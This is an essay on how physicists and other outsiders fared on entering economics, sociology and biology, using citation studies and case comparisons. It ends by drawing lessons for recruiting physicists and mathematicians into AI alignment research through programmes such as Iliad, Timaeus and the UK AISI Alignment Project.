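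In 2006 Watts, Dodds and the sociologist Matthew Salganik tested the rich-get-richer mechanism directly. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands on a website and could download them. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often people in that world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds, and different songs became hits in different ones. This is much better evidence that popularity leads to more popularity than a power law would be, because the researchers controlled what participants could see.

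Sociologists soon began citing physicists' work on networks. Lazer, Mergel and Friedman (2009), in *Co-Citation of Prominent Social Network Articles in Sociology Journals*, examined works cited by at least two network articles in the two leading American sociology journals. Physicists and mathematicians received none of these shared citations in 1990–1992 or 2000, but 23% of them in 2005. Four of the five most cited authors that year were physicists or mathematicians, including Watts, Newman and Barabási. Three-quarters of the citations to physicists and mathematicians came from a single special issue on computation, so the change was less sweeping than it appears from these figures. But half of the eight articles outside that issue cited at least one physicist or mathematician.

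The two fields also had statistical models in common. In 1986 Ove Frank and David Strauss introduced models for social networks in which the probability of a whole network is

P = e^(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …) / Z

where x₁ might be the number of links, x₂ the number of triangles, and so on. The θs determine how strongly people favour each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as the distribution of energy in statistical mechanics, so physicists already had methods for it. Researchers had noticed that models with a term for triangles often produced networks that were either almost empty or almost complete. In 2005 Juyong Park and Newman showed that this jump is a phase transition, which means that it comes from the model itself and better software would not remove it.

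Physicists contributed to the stochastic block model as well. The original version assumes that everyone in a block has about the same number of ties, so it tends to divide the karate club into popular and unpopular members. In 2011 Brian Karrer and Newman let people within a block differ in popularity, and their version recovered the two factions. In the same year Aurélien Decelle, Florent Krzakala and colleagues used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate when blocks are detectable at all. Suppose a large network has two equal blocks, and people have on average a friends in their own block and b in the other. An algorithm that sees only the friendships can do better than guessing only if

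(a − b)² > a + b

An algorithm can detect the two blocks if people average seven friends in their own block and two in the other, because the square of the difference (25) is greater than the sum (9). If the averages are five and four, no algorithm can detect the blocks, however much computing power it has, even though they are real. Mathematicians later proved this. Sociologists can use the result without accepting any claim about universality, since it concerns a model from their own field.

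Researchers from both sides now meet more often. The journal *Network Science* publishes work from the social sciences, physics and computer science, and in 2021 the sociologists' Sunbelt conference and the physicists' NetSci conference were held jointly.

Studies of publications differ on how far the communities have merged. *Twenty Years of Network Science* (Molontay and Nagy, 2020) analysed 31,763 papers by 56,646 authors and called the community "diverse but not divided". However, the sample included only papers that cite at least one of three founding works, by Watts and Strogatz, Barabási and Albert, and Girvan and Newman, so it would omit sociologists who ignore the physicists.

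Maltseva and Batagelj (2018), in *Social Network Analysis*, started from more than 70,000 publications, found mostly by searching for "social network". They found that physicists entered the field in large numbers in the 2000s, followed in the 2010s by a very active group who study the social networks of animals. An earlier study they review, by Brandes and Christian Pich, found that social network analysts and network scientists still formed separate groups based on what they cited, though its data ended in 2007.

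More recent evidence also points to separation. Cui and Dong (2025), in *Mapping the Intellectual Structure of Social Network Research*, compared *Social Networks*, *Network Science* and the more mathematical *Journal of Complex Networks*, and found that very few authors publish in all three. Articles in *Social Networks* cite that journal more than any other source, while those in the *Journal of Complex Networks* most often cite the physics journal *Physical Review E*. Three journals are a small sample, and researchers may read journals where they never publish. But if the fields had fully merged, more authors would probably publish across these journals.

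## Who published where and who cited whom

Sociologists began citing physicists' work on networks within a few years. Economists have taken much less notice of econophysics, at least in print. Several researchers have counted publications and citations to measure the gap, and their counts also help test the 2006 complaint that econophysicists did not know earlier work in economics.

### Ten leading authors

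*The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* (Gingras and Schinckus, 2012) examines where 242 papers by ten leading econophysicists appeared, what they cited and who cited them. Of the papers from 1996 to 2008, 70.5% appeared in physics journals and 21.6% in economics or finance journals. *Physica A* alone published 41.5%.

Of the citations that the papers received, 76.1% came from physics, 7.8% from economics and 4.4% from finance. This is close to citation isolation, in which nearly all of a literature's citations come from itself and its field of origin. The physics share does not prove that physicists in general used the work, because many of those citations may come from other econophysicists, who also publish in physics journals.

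Jovanovic and Schinckus's *Econophysics: A New Challenge for Financial Economics?* (2013) reports that the main physics journals referred to the ten authors 2,506 times from 2002 to 2008. The main economics and finance journals referred to them 401 times, or about 57 times a year for all ten together.

Gingras and Schinckus chose well-known authors rather than a random sample of papers. Economists are more likely to notice a famous econophysicist than an obscure one, so these figures may overstate how often economists cite econophysics as a whole.

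### References to economics

The ten authors cited economists far more than economists cited them. Economics and finance accounted for 46.5% of the references in the ten authors' papers, which suggests that the leading econophysicists did not simply ignore economics.

The difference in size between the two fields does not explain the imbalance. Suppose a small field publishes 100 papers a year and a large one 10,000, with 30 references in each paper. If half the small field's references are to the large one, that makes 1,500 citations a year. The large field could return as many with only 0.5% of its own references, so economists could have balanced the exchange by paying very little attention to the smaller field.

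But the 46.5% does not show that physicists had read the right economics, since a physicist could fill half a reference list with papers on stock returns and still not know Simon's work on firm sizes. The figure is also an average over ten prominent people, who probably knew more economics than most of those who joined the field later. And authors often cite a work to attack it. In *Self-referentiality and asymmetric knowledge flows between journals. The case of economics*, Baccini and Debernardi (2026) found that journals of dissenting economists rely on the leading economics journals more than the leading journals rely on them, and suggest that this is because dissenters have to criticise the mainstream.

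The charge of ignorance therefore holds for particular topics, such as firm sizes, where critics can name the earlier work that physicists missed, but it looks wrong as a general description of the leading authors.

### A larger sample of papers

*Growth and dynamics of Econophysics* (Sharma and Khurana, 2020) examined 1,437 papers from 2000 to 2019 that matched the keyword "econophysics" in the Web of Science database. *Physica A* published 739 of them, just over half. Physics accounted for 31% of the references and economics for 16%.

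The lower figure for economics suggests that a typical econophysics paper engages less with economics than the leading authors' papers did. But the comparison is rough, because Sharma and Khurana could match only 74% of the references to database entries, and the two studies may define economics and finance differently.

Sharma and Khurana's search also missed a lot of work. *Network of Econophysicists* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2004) collected papers by topic, including work on prices, firm sizes, wealth and trade networks, and found 662 papers by 556 authors between 1992 and April 2003. That is nearly 60 a year while the field was still young. Their total averages only about 72 a year from 2000 to 2019, a mostly later period. A physicist who submits to an economics journal has a good reason to leave out the word "econophysics", so the missing papers may well include many of those that reached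 economists.

Sharma and Khurana also mapped which authors had written papers together. The largest connected group contained only 547 of the 1,834 authors, and the next largest contained about 2%. China had the most authors, and they worked mostly with colleagues in China. East China University of Science and Technology had 38 authors in the sample, while Boston University, where Stanley worked, had 30. Readers can learn little about most of these people from a study of ten famous names.

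### Influence without citations

Citations are a poor measure of how much people use research. An investor can estimate trading costs with the square-root law without citing anyone. An economist who learns about tail exponents from Gabaix's survey may cite Gabaix rather than the physicists who measured them.

Looking for shared vocabulary does not solve the problem, because the two fields use the same term differently. Since the 1990s financial economists have published papers on Lévy processes, a family of random processes that includes the one behind Mandelbrot's model. Jovanovic and Schinckus point out that the mathematicians and financial economists who wrote these papers usually mean processes with occasional jumps, whereas econophysicists mean the stable ones. Each side can therefore think the other is discussing the same thing. Physicists believe their work is new, while economists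 believe they dealt with it in the 1970s.

Finance can also influence physics. In *When Financial Economics influence Physics*, Jovanovic, Mantegna and Schinckus (2019) argue that work on markets has changed how physicists think about systems out of equilibrium, separating signals from noise, and the role of information in complex systems. Mantegna helped found econophysics, and the argument rests on three examples, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how common it is.

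### New journals, conferences and degrees

Econophysicists were much more successful at establishing themselves within physics. Gingras and Schinckus found that econophysics made up 0.2% of the papers in *Physica A* in 1996 and 20.3% in 2007. *Econophysics: Empirical facts and agent-based models* reports that by 2009 the field had several regular conference series, and leading physics journals such as *Reviews of Modern Physics* and *Physical Review Letters* published its papers.

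Jovanovic and Schinckus write that econophysicists created two journals, *Quantitative Finance* and the *Journal of Economic Interaction and Coordination*, within economics rather than physics to reach financial economists. Citation studies may count papers in such journals as economics or finance, so the 21.6% of papers that Gingras and Schinckus found in those fields may not all have been accepted by journals that economists already ran.

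The teaching of econophysics began mostly in physics. By 2008 physicists at the universities of Warsaw and Wrocław had set up graduate courses in the subject. Banerjee and Mitra (2023), in *International Centre for the Advancement of Multidisciplinary Studies on Socio-Economic Systems*, report that Leiden University had offered a course for 11 years. They name at least two professors with econophysics in their titles, Diego Garlaschelli at Leiden and Tiziana Di Matteo at King's College London. Di Matteo was one of the conference organisers who complained in 2007 that no university had a chair in the subject.

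Sociophysics grew alongside econophysics and applies similar methods to opinions, voting and other social behaviour. Banerjee and Mitra counted publications in both fields with Google Scholar and found substantial but slower than exponential growth from 1995 to 2021. The German Physical Society has had a prize for young researchers in the two fields since 2002.

Larger plans mostly failed:

- In 2011 Dirk Helbing and colleagues sought one billion euros from the European Commission for a project that would simulate economies and societies on a global scale. They lost in the final round.
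- In 2011 a committee at the Indian Statistical Institute called a proposed centre for econophysics and quantitative finance important, but recommended a research project instead.
- In 2012 Siew Ann Cheong asked Singapore's National Research Foundation for 20 to 50 million Singapore dollars for a network of Asian economic observatories, without success.
- In 2016 Bikas Chakrabarti proposed an international visiting centre to the economist Martin Shubik, who thought it would need about $5 million to start. Shubik was too old and ill to lead the fundraising and died in 2018.

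Banerjee and Mitra, who want a centre of their own, suspect that the funders saw too little evidence of immediate usefulness, but this is a guess. Complexity science has done better in Austria, where the Complexity Science Hub opened in Vienna in 2015 with a broader remit that includes big data.

Financial economics also began with outsiders, but these were economists who took over existing finance journals and teaching posts, while econophysicists mostly built new ones alongside the old. When Harry Markowitz defended his thesis on portfolio choice, Milton Friedman objected that it was not economics, mathematics or business administration. At the time, American business schools taught finance mainly as a practical subject, but in the 1960s they began hiring economists, who brought their own methods and trained the next generation. The *Journal of Finance* and the *Journal of Business* changed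 their editorial policies to favour the new work. Jovanovic and Schinckus see many similarities between this history and that of econophysics, including new data and new mathematics.

### Submissions to economics journals

Econophysicists may never have tried to reach economists, which could explain the citation record. Their papers counted towards a career in physics regardless of what economists thought, and Roehner considered avoiding economics referees an advantage.

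Jovanovic and Schinckus sent a questionnaire to 27 leading econophysicists. Most had submitted papers to ranked economics journals, so the concentration of their work in physics journals was not entirely by choice.

The survey is weaker evidence about why economics journals rejected papers. Jovanovic and Schinckus call it informal, and it covers only the econophysicists' side. An author may blame prejudice when the referee rejected the paper for poor statistics or for a result that economists already knew. Leading economics journals also reject most papers by economists, so finding out whether they treat physicists more harshly would require comparing acceptance rates for papers of similar quality and reading the referees' reports. Leading econophysicists are the most likely to submit to these journals, so their answers may not apply to the rest of the field.

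### How inward-looking economics is

Economists cite few outsiders. A 2002 study by Rik Pieters and Hans Baumgartner examined citations from 1995 to 1997, just as econophysics was getting its name. According to figures on the blog Decision Science News, about 90% of citations in economics stayed within the discipline. Neighbouring disciplines cited economics 4,333 times, and economics cited them 601 times. Finance received 79% of those 601 citations, leaving about 126 for all the others. The five economics journals in the study cited no journals in psychology, anthropology, management or marketing.

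Researchers have since argued about whether economics is unusually insular, and Baccini and Debernardi describe the main positions. Marion Fourcade and colleagues argued in 2015 that economics is uniquely insular among the social sciences. Joshua Angrist and colleagues replied in 2020 that it is relatively insular but not uniquely so, and that it strongly influences other fields. Economics does influence other fields, but that does not answer the complaint that economists borrow little from them.

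Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023), in *The interdisciplinarity of economics*, found that economics was uniquely insular for much of its history but opened up quickly after the 1990s, mainly to management and environmental science. Economics and management still remain the least outward-looking of the social sciences and humanities. The most influential economics journals contributed little to this change, unlike their counterparts in the other major social sciences.

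Baccini and Debernardi studied about 258,000 articles in some 700 economics journals, from three periods before and after the financial crisis. The table shows the share of references that went to other work in economics, under three definitions of an economics journal.

| Definition of an economics journal | 2006–2008 | 2012–2014 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrower list used by Truc and colleagues | 59.1% | 56.0% | 50.2% |
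| EconLit, an index of economics journals | 59.6% | 58.5% | 54.2% |
| OpenAlex, a general database of research | 74.0% | 74.1% | 71.0% |

The level depends heavily on the definition, but all three show economics becoming somewhat more open. The leading journals did not become more open. Baccini and Debernardi identified a core of 33 journals, including the five most prestigious, and a separate group of top finance journals. In both groups, more than 80% of references went to economics or finance journals. The core became more closed after the crisis, as the share of its references that stayed within the group rose from 47.9% to 50.8%. The corresponding share for the finance group fell slightly, from 53.2% to 51.1%.

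Baccini and Debernardi also measured which groups depend on which. They took the share of one group's references that went to a second group and subtracted the share of the second group's references that went to the first. For example, if 20% of references in labour economics went to the core and 5% of the core's references went to labour economics, the difference would be 15 percentage points. Every other group of journals in the study relied on the core more than the core relied on it, including finance, the part of economics closest to most econophysics.

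Less than a fifth of leading economists' references are to work outside economics, and econophysicists compete for that share with psychologists, statisticians, sociologists and everyone else. This makes their low citation counts less surprising, and weaker evidence that economists object to physicists in particular.

In *Does cross-fertilization occur in recent macroeconomics?* (2025), Baccini, Cioni and colleagues compared 2,299 articles on agent-based models of whole economies and on the DSGE models that many central banks use. They measured the similarity of two articles by the number of works both cited. The two literatures drew on different sets of works, and there was no evidence that their authors collaborated. Influence ran entirely from DSGE models to agent-based ones. Many agent-based modellers are economists, so a background in physics cannot be the only reason that mainstream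 economists overlook a body of work.

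## Why some of the work was accepted and most was not

Economists' habit of citing one another cannot explain the whole record, because economists accepted some of the physicists' work and several of the migrations were into other fields. The table compares the eight cases. "Size of claim" refers to the migrants' most ambitious claims.

| Case | Had the host field asked the question? | Data | New result? | Statistical standard | Bridging author | Size of claim | Outcome |
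|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tails | Yes | Excellent | Partly | Crude methods, huge samples | Gabaix | Large | Accepted as fact, but economists already knew most of it |
| Random money exchange | Yes | Good for income, almost none for money | Mostly not | Curve fitting | Rosser | Large | Economists mostly ignored it |
| Crash prediction | Yes | Good prices, few crashes | Yes | Weak | Ledoit | Large | Little accepted, even by physicists |
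| Price impact and noisy correlations | Yes | Excellent | Yes | High | Gabaix | Narrow | Investors use it, and leading journals published it |
| Agent-based economics | Partly | Good for markets, poor for whole economies | Yes | Weak at first | Arthur, LeBaron, Hommes | Large | Some central banks use it, few economists do |
| Self-organized criticality | Partly | Good in the laboratory, poor for fossils | Yes | Weak at first | Plenz | Very large | Neuroscientists and plasma physicists kept weaker versions |
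| Edge of chaos | Partly | Poor at first | Yes | Main experiment failed to replicate | Kauffman | Very large | Biologists kept attractors, and the general law faded |
| Network science | Yes | Excellent | Partly | Weak for power laws, strong for algorithms | Watts | Large | Sociologists took up methods and disputed the universal law |

Bridging authors do little to explain why some work succeeded and some failed, because every case had one. Even the crash model had Olivier Ledoit, who helped develop shrinkage and wrote a paper on the model with Johansen and Sornette in 2000.

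The breadth of a claim is a better guide to how it was received. The only narrow claim had the best reception. When the migrating scientists made broader claims, the host field often adopted only part of their work, such as an algorithm or an exponent.

### How much eight cases can show

These cases were chosen partly because they struggled for acceptance, so they cannot show how often migrations succeed. They are also weak evidence of why migrations fail. Most of the migrants made sweeping claims, but that helps explain their difficulties only if successful migrants made fewer of them. Max Delbrück, a physicist who helped found molecular biology, was also ambitious, and hoped that living things would reveal new physical principles.

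Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of six features. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. The work on price impact made a narrow claim, had excellent data and addressed a question that investors already cared about, so we can't tell from that case which of these mattered most. The cases also overlap. Five concern economics or finance, and Bouchaud, Farmer and Gabaix each appear in more than one.

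An economist is more likely to join physicists whose work already looks promising, so a bridging author may be a sign of good work rather than a reason for its success. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which work was accepted, which makes it easy to see weak statistics in the work that wasn't.

The cases can still count against an explanation that claims to cover everything, since one clear exception is enough for that.

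### Was the work poor or already known?

Crash prediction best supports this explanation. Bouchaud and his colleagues had good reason to welcome a physicist's theory of markets, and their firm had bet money on one of its forecasts. They still rejected the theory, so economists' prejudice isn't needed to explain its rejection.

Bad work also makes readers less willing to consider good work. *Breaking down the barriers between econophysics and financial economics* (Jovanovic and Schinckus, 2016) quotes Lux's complaint that econophysicists kept accusing economists of believing that returns are Gaussian. Anyone could refute the accusation by opening a finance journal. Some early papers gave the impression that nobody had analysed financial data before. An economist who got that impression from an introduction had little reason to trust the rest of the paper.

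Originality and accuracy do not fully explain why network science was accepted. Preferential attachment was at least the third version of an idea that Simon and Price had already published, and it often fits real networks badly. Yet it made Barabási one of the authors whom sociologists of networks cited most in 2005.

### Does economics exclude what does not fit its theory?

The sociologist Richard Whitley's influential book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) treats a science as a system in which researchers compete for reputation among their colleagues. Fields differ in how much their members depend on the same colleagues for recognition, and in how much they agree on which problems matter and how to solve them.

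Whitley called economics in the English-speaking world a "partitioned bureaucracy". Economists learn the same core theory from similar textbooks, and those who control the leading journals and jobs judge work by it. Applied research is messier and carries less prestige. The partition protects the core, because economists can treat an awkward finding in an applied area as a problem for that area. On this account, we would expect economists to tolerate outsiders' measurements but reject work that requires a different core theory.

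Most economists declined to adopt agent-based models, probably because doing so meant giving up rational expectations and equilibrium. Dislike of physicists cannot explain this, since economists built many of the models. Makowsky's complaint that the models are badly described is a rival explanation, but it does not account for the rejection of well-described ones.

Whitley's account fits self-organized criticality less well. It implies that journals such as the *American Economic Review* should have protected the core theory of economics, but the *Review* published Scheinkman and Woodford's sandpile model of the economy in 1994. Palaeontologists also resisted Bak's claims, though they have no comparable core theory to protect.

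A narrower version of the account fits the sandpile paper better. *Disciplined reasoning* (Hylmö, 2018) draws on interviews with economists and 25 years of expert reports on candidates for professorships at four top Swedish universities. It argues that a shared style of reasoning separates mainstream economists from dissenters. If so, economists can accept a surprising conclusion from someone who reasons as they do. Scheinkman and Woodford were economists writing about firms, orders and inventories, whereas Bak wrote about sandpiles. The evidence comes from one small country, but its economists publish in the same international journals as economists elsewhere.

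Economics has also become more open to other disciplines, but Truc and colleagues found that the leading journals contributed little to this change. Those journals matter most in Whitley's account, so his account has held up better than the overall trend suggests.

### Could physicists do without economists?

Shalizi offered a different kind of explanation in *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, beginning with the job market. Physics departments had long produced far more PhDs than there were professorships. Shalizi compared this to Malthus's theory of overpopulation, in which war, disease, birth control or emigration relieves the pressure. Going into industry is like birth control, because physicists who do so train no new physicists, and taking up a new subject is like emigration.

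Learning another discipline from the beginning is painful after a PhD. Scientists who move to a new field find it much easier to decide that it needs exactly the skills they already have, especially if those skills are new and exciting in their original field. If the first attempts appear to succeed, other scientists follow. Shalizi pointed out that these attempts may appear to succeed only because the newcomers do not know the field well enough to recognise failure. He recalled many conversations in which colleagues defined physics as whatever one could study with its methods.

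Shalizi called these semi-informed guesses. He had not checked whether econophysics grew faster than expected from chance and fashion alone. He also thought literary scholars had done something similar when they turned to cultural studies, which would make the pattern less peculiar to physics.

The job shortage explains why physicists left, but not why they could ignore economists after entering their subject. They could do so because publishing in physics journals let them build careers without convincing any economists.

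The result is clearest in the money exchange models. A 2026 paper still mixes up money, wealth and income, despite the earlier criticism. An economics referee would probably have objected, but the paper could be published without one.

The work on price impact shows that independence from economists need not be harmful. Bouchaud and his colleagues at Capital Fund Management depended on economists even less, since they could support themselves by trading. But a fund that misjudges its trading costs loses money, so they had an outside check at least as strict as a referee. Independence seems to do most damage when migrants have no outside check on their mistakes.

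It also cannot explain why economics journals turned away the papers that leading econophysicists did send them.

### Do the two fields want different things from a model?

Jovanovic and Schinckus identify four barriers between econophysicists and financial economists:

- **Writing.** Economists expect a paper to review earlier work at length and show what it adds. Physicists care more about what a result is good for and cite less.
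- **Vocabulary.** The two groups use the same terms for different ideas. Mandelbrot chose stable distributions for their mathematical properties, while econophysicists came to power laws through the physics of critical points. Economists therefore tend to mistake econophysics for an extension of Mandelbrot's work.
- **Testing.** Econophysicists often identified power laws by eye.
- **Explanation.** They rarely gave an economic reason for the patterns they found.

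The third barrier goes back to the 1960s, when financial economists established their subject as a science partly by rejecting chartists, investors who tried to predict prices from the shapes of graphs. To people with that training, a physicist who pointed to a straight line on logarithmic axes looked like another chartist. Economists already had extreme-value theory, though most physicists did not use it, so Jovanovic and Schinckus exaggerate when they write that real tests for power laws were missing.

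The fourth and deepest barrier is a disagreement about what counts as an explanation. A physicist who shows that a market behaves like a system near a critical point may think this already explains the power law, because renormalization shows why the details don't affect it. An economist wants to know what the people in the market gain by acting as they do. In 2005 Durlauf complained that econophysics had generally failed to produce "economically insightful" models.

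Economists have a practical reason to prefer models of people's goals to patterns fitted to past data. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such a pattern may disappear when a government tries to exploit it, because people change their behaviour. If a regulator taxed large trades, a power law fitted to past trades would not show how funds would split their orders to avoid the tax, but a model of what the funds are trying to achieve might.

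Jovanovic and Schinckus reply that econophysics does have a theory, the physics of critical points, which physicists rarely explain to outsiders. Knowing this theory helps economists understand why physicists thought power laws were so significant. It does not show that the physicists were right, because nobody has established that markets are near a critical point.

The work on fat tails is the best evidence that the form of an explanation affected whether economists accepted it. Stanley's group published its measurements in physics journals. Some of its members then worked with Gabaix on a theory in which funds choose how to trade, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it. That theory brought the measurements to economists' attention, but the measurements have since held up better than the theory.

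The crash model is a problem for this view. Its investors act on a sensible motive, which is the kind of explanation economists recognise, but that was not enough for the model to be accepted when its forecasts were unreliable.

ARCH models are another awkward example, because economists embraced them even though they describe how volatility changes without explaining why, much as a physicist's power law describes returns. Jovanovic and Schinckus suggest that economists accepted ARCH because it came with statistical tests and because they could use it to test whether markets are efficient. They admit that these differences may seem slight. A simpler reason, in line with Hylmö's findings, is that Engle, who developed ARCH, was an economist and wrote in the style economists expected.

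Econophysicists often describe the disagreement more simply, saying that economists start from first principles and physicists from data. Ausloos, Jovanovic and Schinckus (2016) call this contrast very confusing, and the cases support them. ARCH, which came from economics, starts from data, while the physicists' crash model starts from a principle about what investors demand.

### Psychologists who changed economics

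The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky challenged the assumption that people are rational, as many econophysicists did. But economists absorbed the psychologists' work into behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the rational ideal. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and the economist Richard Thaler, who worked closely with him, won it in 2017.

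They also faced hostility at first. Eric Wanner, who ran the programme that funded them, recalled that finance economists at a 1986 conference in Chicago tried to laugh behavioural finance "out of existence". Early ridicule therefore does not reliably predict eventual rejection.

Behavioral economics succeeded partly because sceptics could check its results themselves. Psychologists had found that people often choose a safe bet over a risky one but then put a higher price on the risky one. *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that this finding was mistaken. They considered 13 possible explanations, including that the subjects had no real money at stake and that the subjects distrusted psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving people in experiments. The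 effect remained after Grether and Plott removed these flaws. Hostile economists could run this experiment under rules that other economists trusted, but they could not test claims about the crash of 1987 in the same way, because it can't be rerun.

Kahneman and Tversky also offered a replacement that looked familiar. In the standard theory, a person picks the gamble with the highest value of

Σ p · u(W + x)

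where p is the probability of each outcome, x is the gain or loss, W is the person's wealth and u measures satisfaction. In their prospect theory, the person maximises

Σ w(p) · v(x)

where w adjusts the probabilities and v counts losses more heavily than gains. For example, if losses count double and the probabilities need no adjustment, a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 has a value of 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45. The person refuses it, although it pays $5 on average. An economist could put the new functions into an existing model and carry on.

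An earlier generation of behavioural economists also challenged perfect rationality, but they rejected the maximising framework. Starting in the 1940s and 1950s, George Katona used surveys to study consumers, and Herbert Simon argued that people settle for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. Simon won a Nobel prize in 1978, but economists mostly cited a single paper of his from 1955, the one closest to their own mathematical style. They absorbed the later generation, which kept the form of their models. This is evidence against the simple claim that economics excludes whatever contradicts its theory, and it supports Hylmö's version.

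The two generations also published in different places. Members of the older tradition helped to build a separate society and specialised journals, while Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler mostly aimed at the leading general journals. Svorenčík and Truc found that Thaler published only one article in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, in the mid-2000s. Kahneman and Tversky could have had excellent careers in psychology without persuading economists, so a secure position in another field does not stop migrants from trying to persuade the host field.

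Money helped, though not in large amounts. While at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Wanner asked Kahneman how to bring psychology and economics together. Kahneman told him it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that he should support economists "who were willing to be influenced". The foundation's first grant for this purpose paid for Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver. Wanner later led the Russell Sage Foundation, which says it put $8.3 million into the field over about 25 years. From 1994, some of that money paid for two-week summer schools, each for about 30 advanced students and junior academics. Several of them became leading economists.

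Nobody can say how much each of these advantages contributed, since the successful group had all of them. The group may also have been lucky in its timing. Simon attacked economics when economists were confident in their theory, while Kahneman and Tversky arrived when several research programmes in economics were in trouble. But good timing cannot have been enough, because the crisis of 2008 gave econophysicists at least as good an opportunity and brought them little new influence among economists.

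## What the record implies for recruiting researchers into AI alignment

Most of the migrants in the eight cases arrived uninvited, but alignment researchers are inviting physicists, mathematicians and economists into their field, and often paying them. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the field's goal as AI that does what people intend without causing harm along the way, and that people can still oversee and control.

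### Which field is the host?

A physicist who moves into alignment research, a young and small field, also enters machine learning, whose researchers build and study the same neural networks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 97.1% of 2,182 AI safety papers appeared at machine learning or natural language processing venues.

Machine learning is a closer match than alignment to economics in the earlier cases, because it is the established discipline. Many alignment researchers came to machine learning from other fields. Alignment researchers decide who gets a fellowship, but engineers at AI companies decide whether a method ends up in the systems people use. So a recruit could impress other alignment researchers and still have no effect on AI, much as an econophysicist could be well known to readers of *Physica A* and unknown to economists.

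### The argument for people with a physicist's training

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the bluntest case for recruiting physicists. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and gets small but tangible results. Funders can see that Bob is producing something but can't easily measure whether it matters. Bob stays, and over time the field fills with people like him.

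Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs for much of this. He wants people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, because in his experience physicists who understand the hard problems immediately see ways to attack them. He would also like them to form a community "mostly-separate" from the current field, so that field doesn't draw them back to easy problems.

The story about Alice and Bob is plausible for any field in which output is easier to measure than importance. The evidence that physicists would do better is much weaker, since it consists of Wentworth's own impressions. Physicists also immediately saw ways to tackle markets and evolution, and as Shalizi warned, newcomers may feel they are succeeding because they don't know enough to recognise failure.

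One reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that much of this supposed searching under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can solve. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of trainees at MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. Another reviewer found the account of recruitment insightful but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

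### What the programmes have produced

Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, recruits from much the same disciplines as the Santa Fe Institute. It pairs about 20 researchers from the complex systems sciences with AI safety mentors for a three-month summer fellowship.

Iliad looks for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. It runs research fellowships and a month-long course. In May 2026, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, with lecture notes, exercises and coding problems. Later that year, Iliad added three more groups of fellows, all starting before January. Iliad explained in *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* (2026) that "Timelines are short", meaning very capable AI may arrive soon.

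Iliad chose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength", according to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. The physicists in the earlier cases usually knew enough mathematics, but they lacked statistics and knowledge of the field they were entering. Iliad's course may provide some of that field knowledge, since it surveys alignment broadly.

Timaeus, a research organisation, works on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes how an idealised learner weighs accuracy against complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

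n · L + λ · log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose one solution has an error 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 5 higher. The learner prefers the simpler solution up to about 4,200 examples and the more accurate one after that. The switch is abrupt. At 3,000 examples the odds are more than 20,000 to one for the simpler solution, and at 6,000 they are more than ten million to one against it.

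This is a phase transition in a fairly precise sense. A reader of *Announcing Timaeus* complained that people often use the term merely because a graph of the network's error has an S-shape, which is weaker evidence. Econophysicists drew the same kind of conclusion from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Engineers train real networks by gradual adjustment, which is not how the idealised learner learns, so someone has to test whether the theory applies to real networks.

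Timaeus has been doing that. It reported in *Timaeus in 2024* that a series of its papers had verified key predictions and that its methods now worked on models with billions of parameters. The research community's website, Developmental Interpretability, lists further papers from January 2026. Gordon and colleagues borrow from spectroscopy, which infers a physical system's structure from its response to disturbances. Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. These are testable claims about systems that anyone can examine, which puts Timaeus ahead of much early complexity science. But papers by members of the community do not show that anyone outside it uses the methods.

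The largest of these efforts is UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects. The British government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a network will learn. Ganguli already had experience in machine learning, having helped to develop the theory of order and chaos in neural networks.

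It is too early to judge the results of these grants. The funding may also be less steady than it first appeared. UK AISI originally promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. The fund's £27 million is far more than the Russell Sage Foundation spent on behavioural economics, but that foundation kept funding the field for about 25 years.

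### Rediscovery in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers were doing this for language models by 2016 and had a popular annual workshop from 2018. A second group, mostly from outside NLP and often worried about existential risk, began studying language models in 2021 and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how the newcomers repeated many of the older group's methods, findings and arguments.

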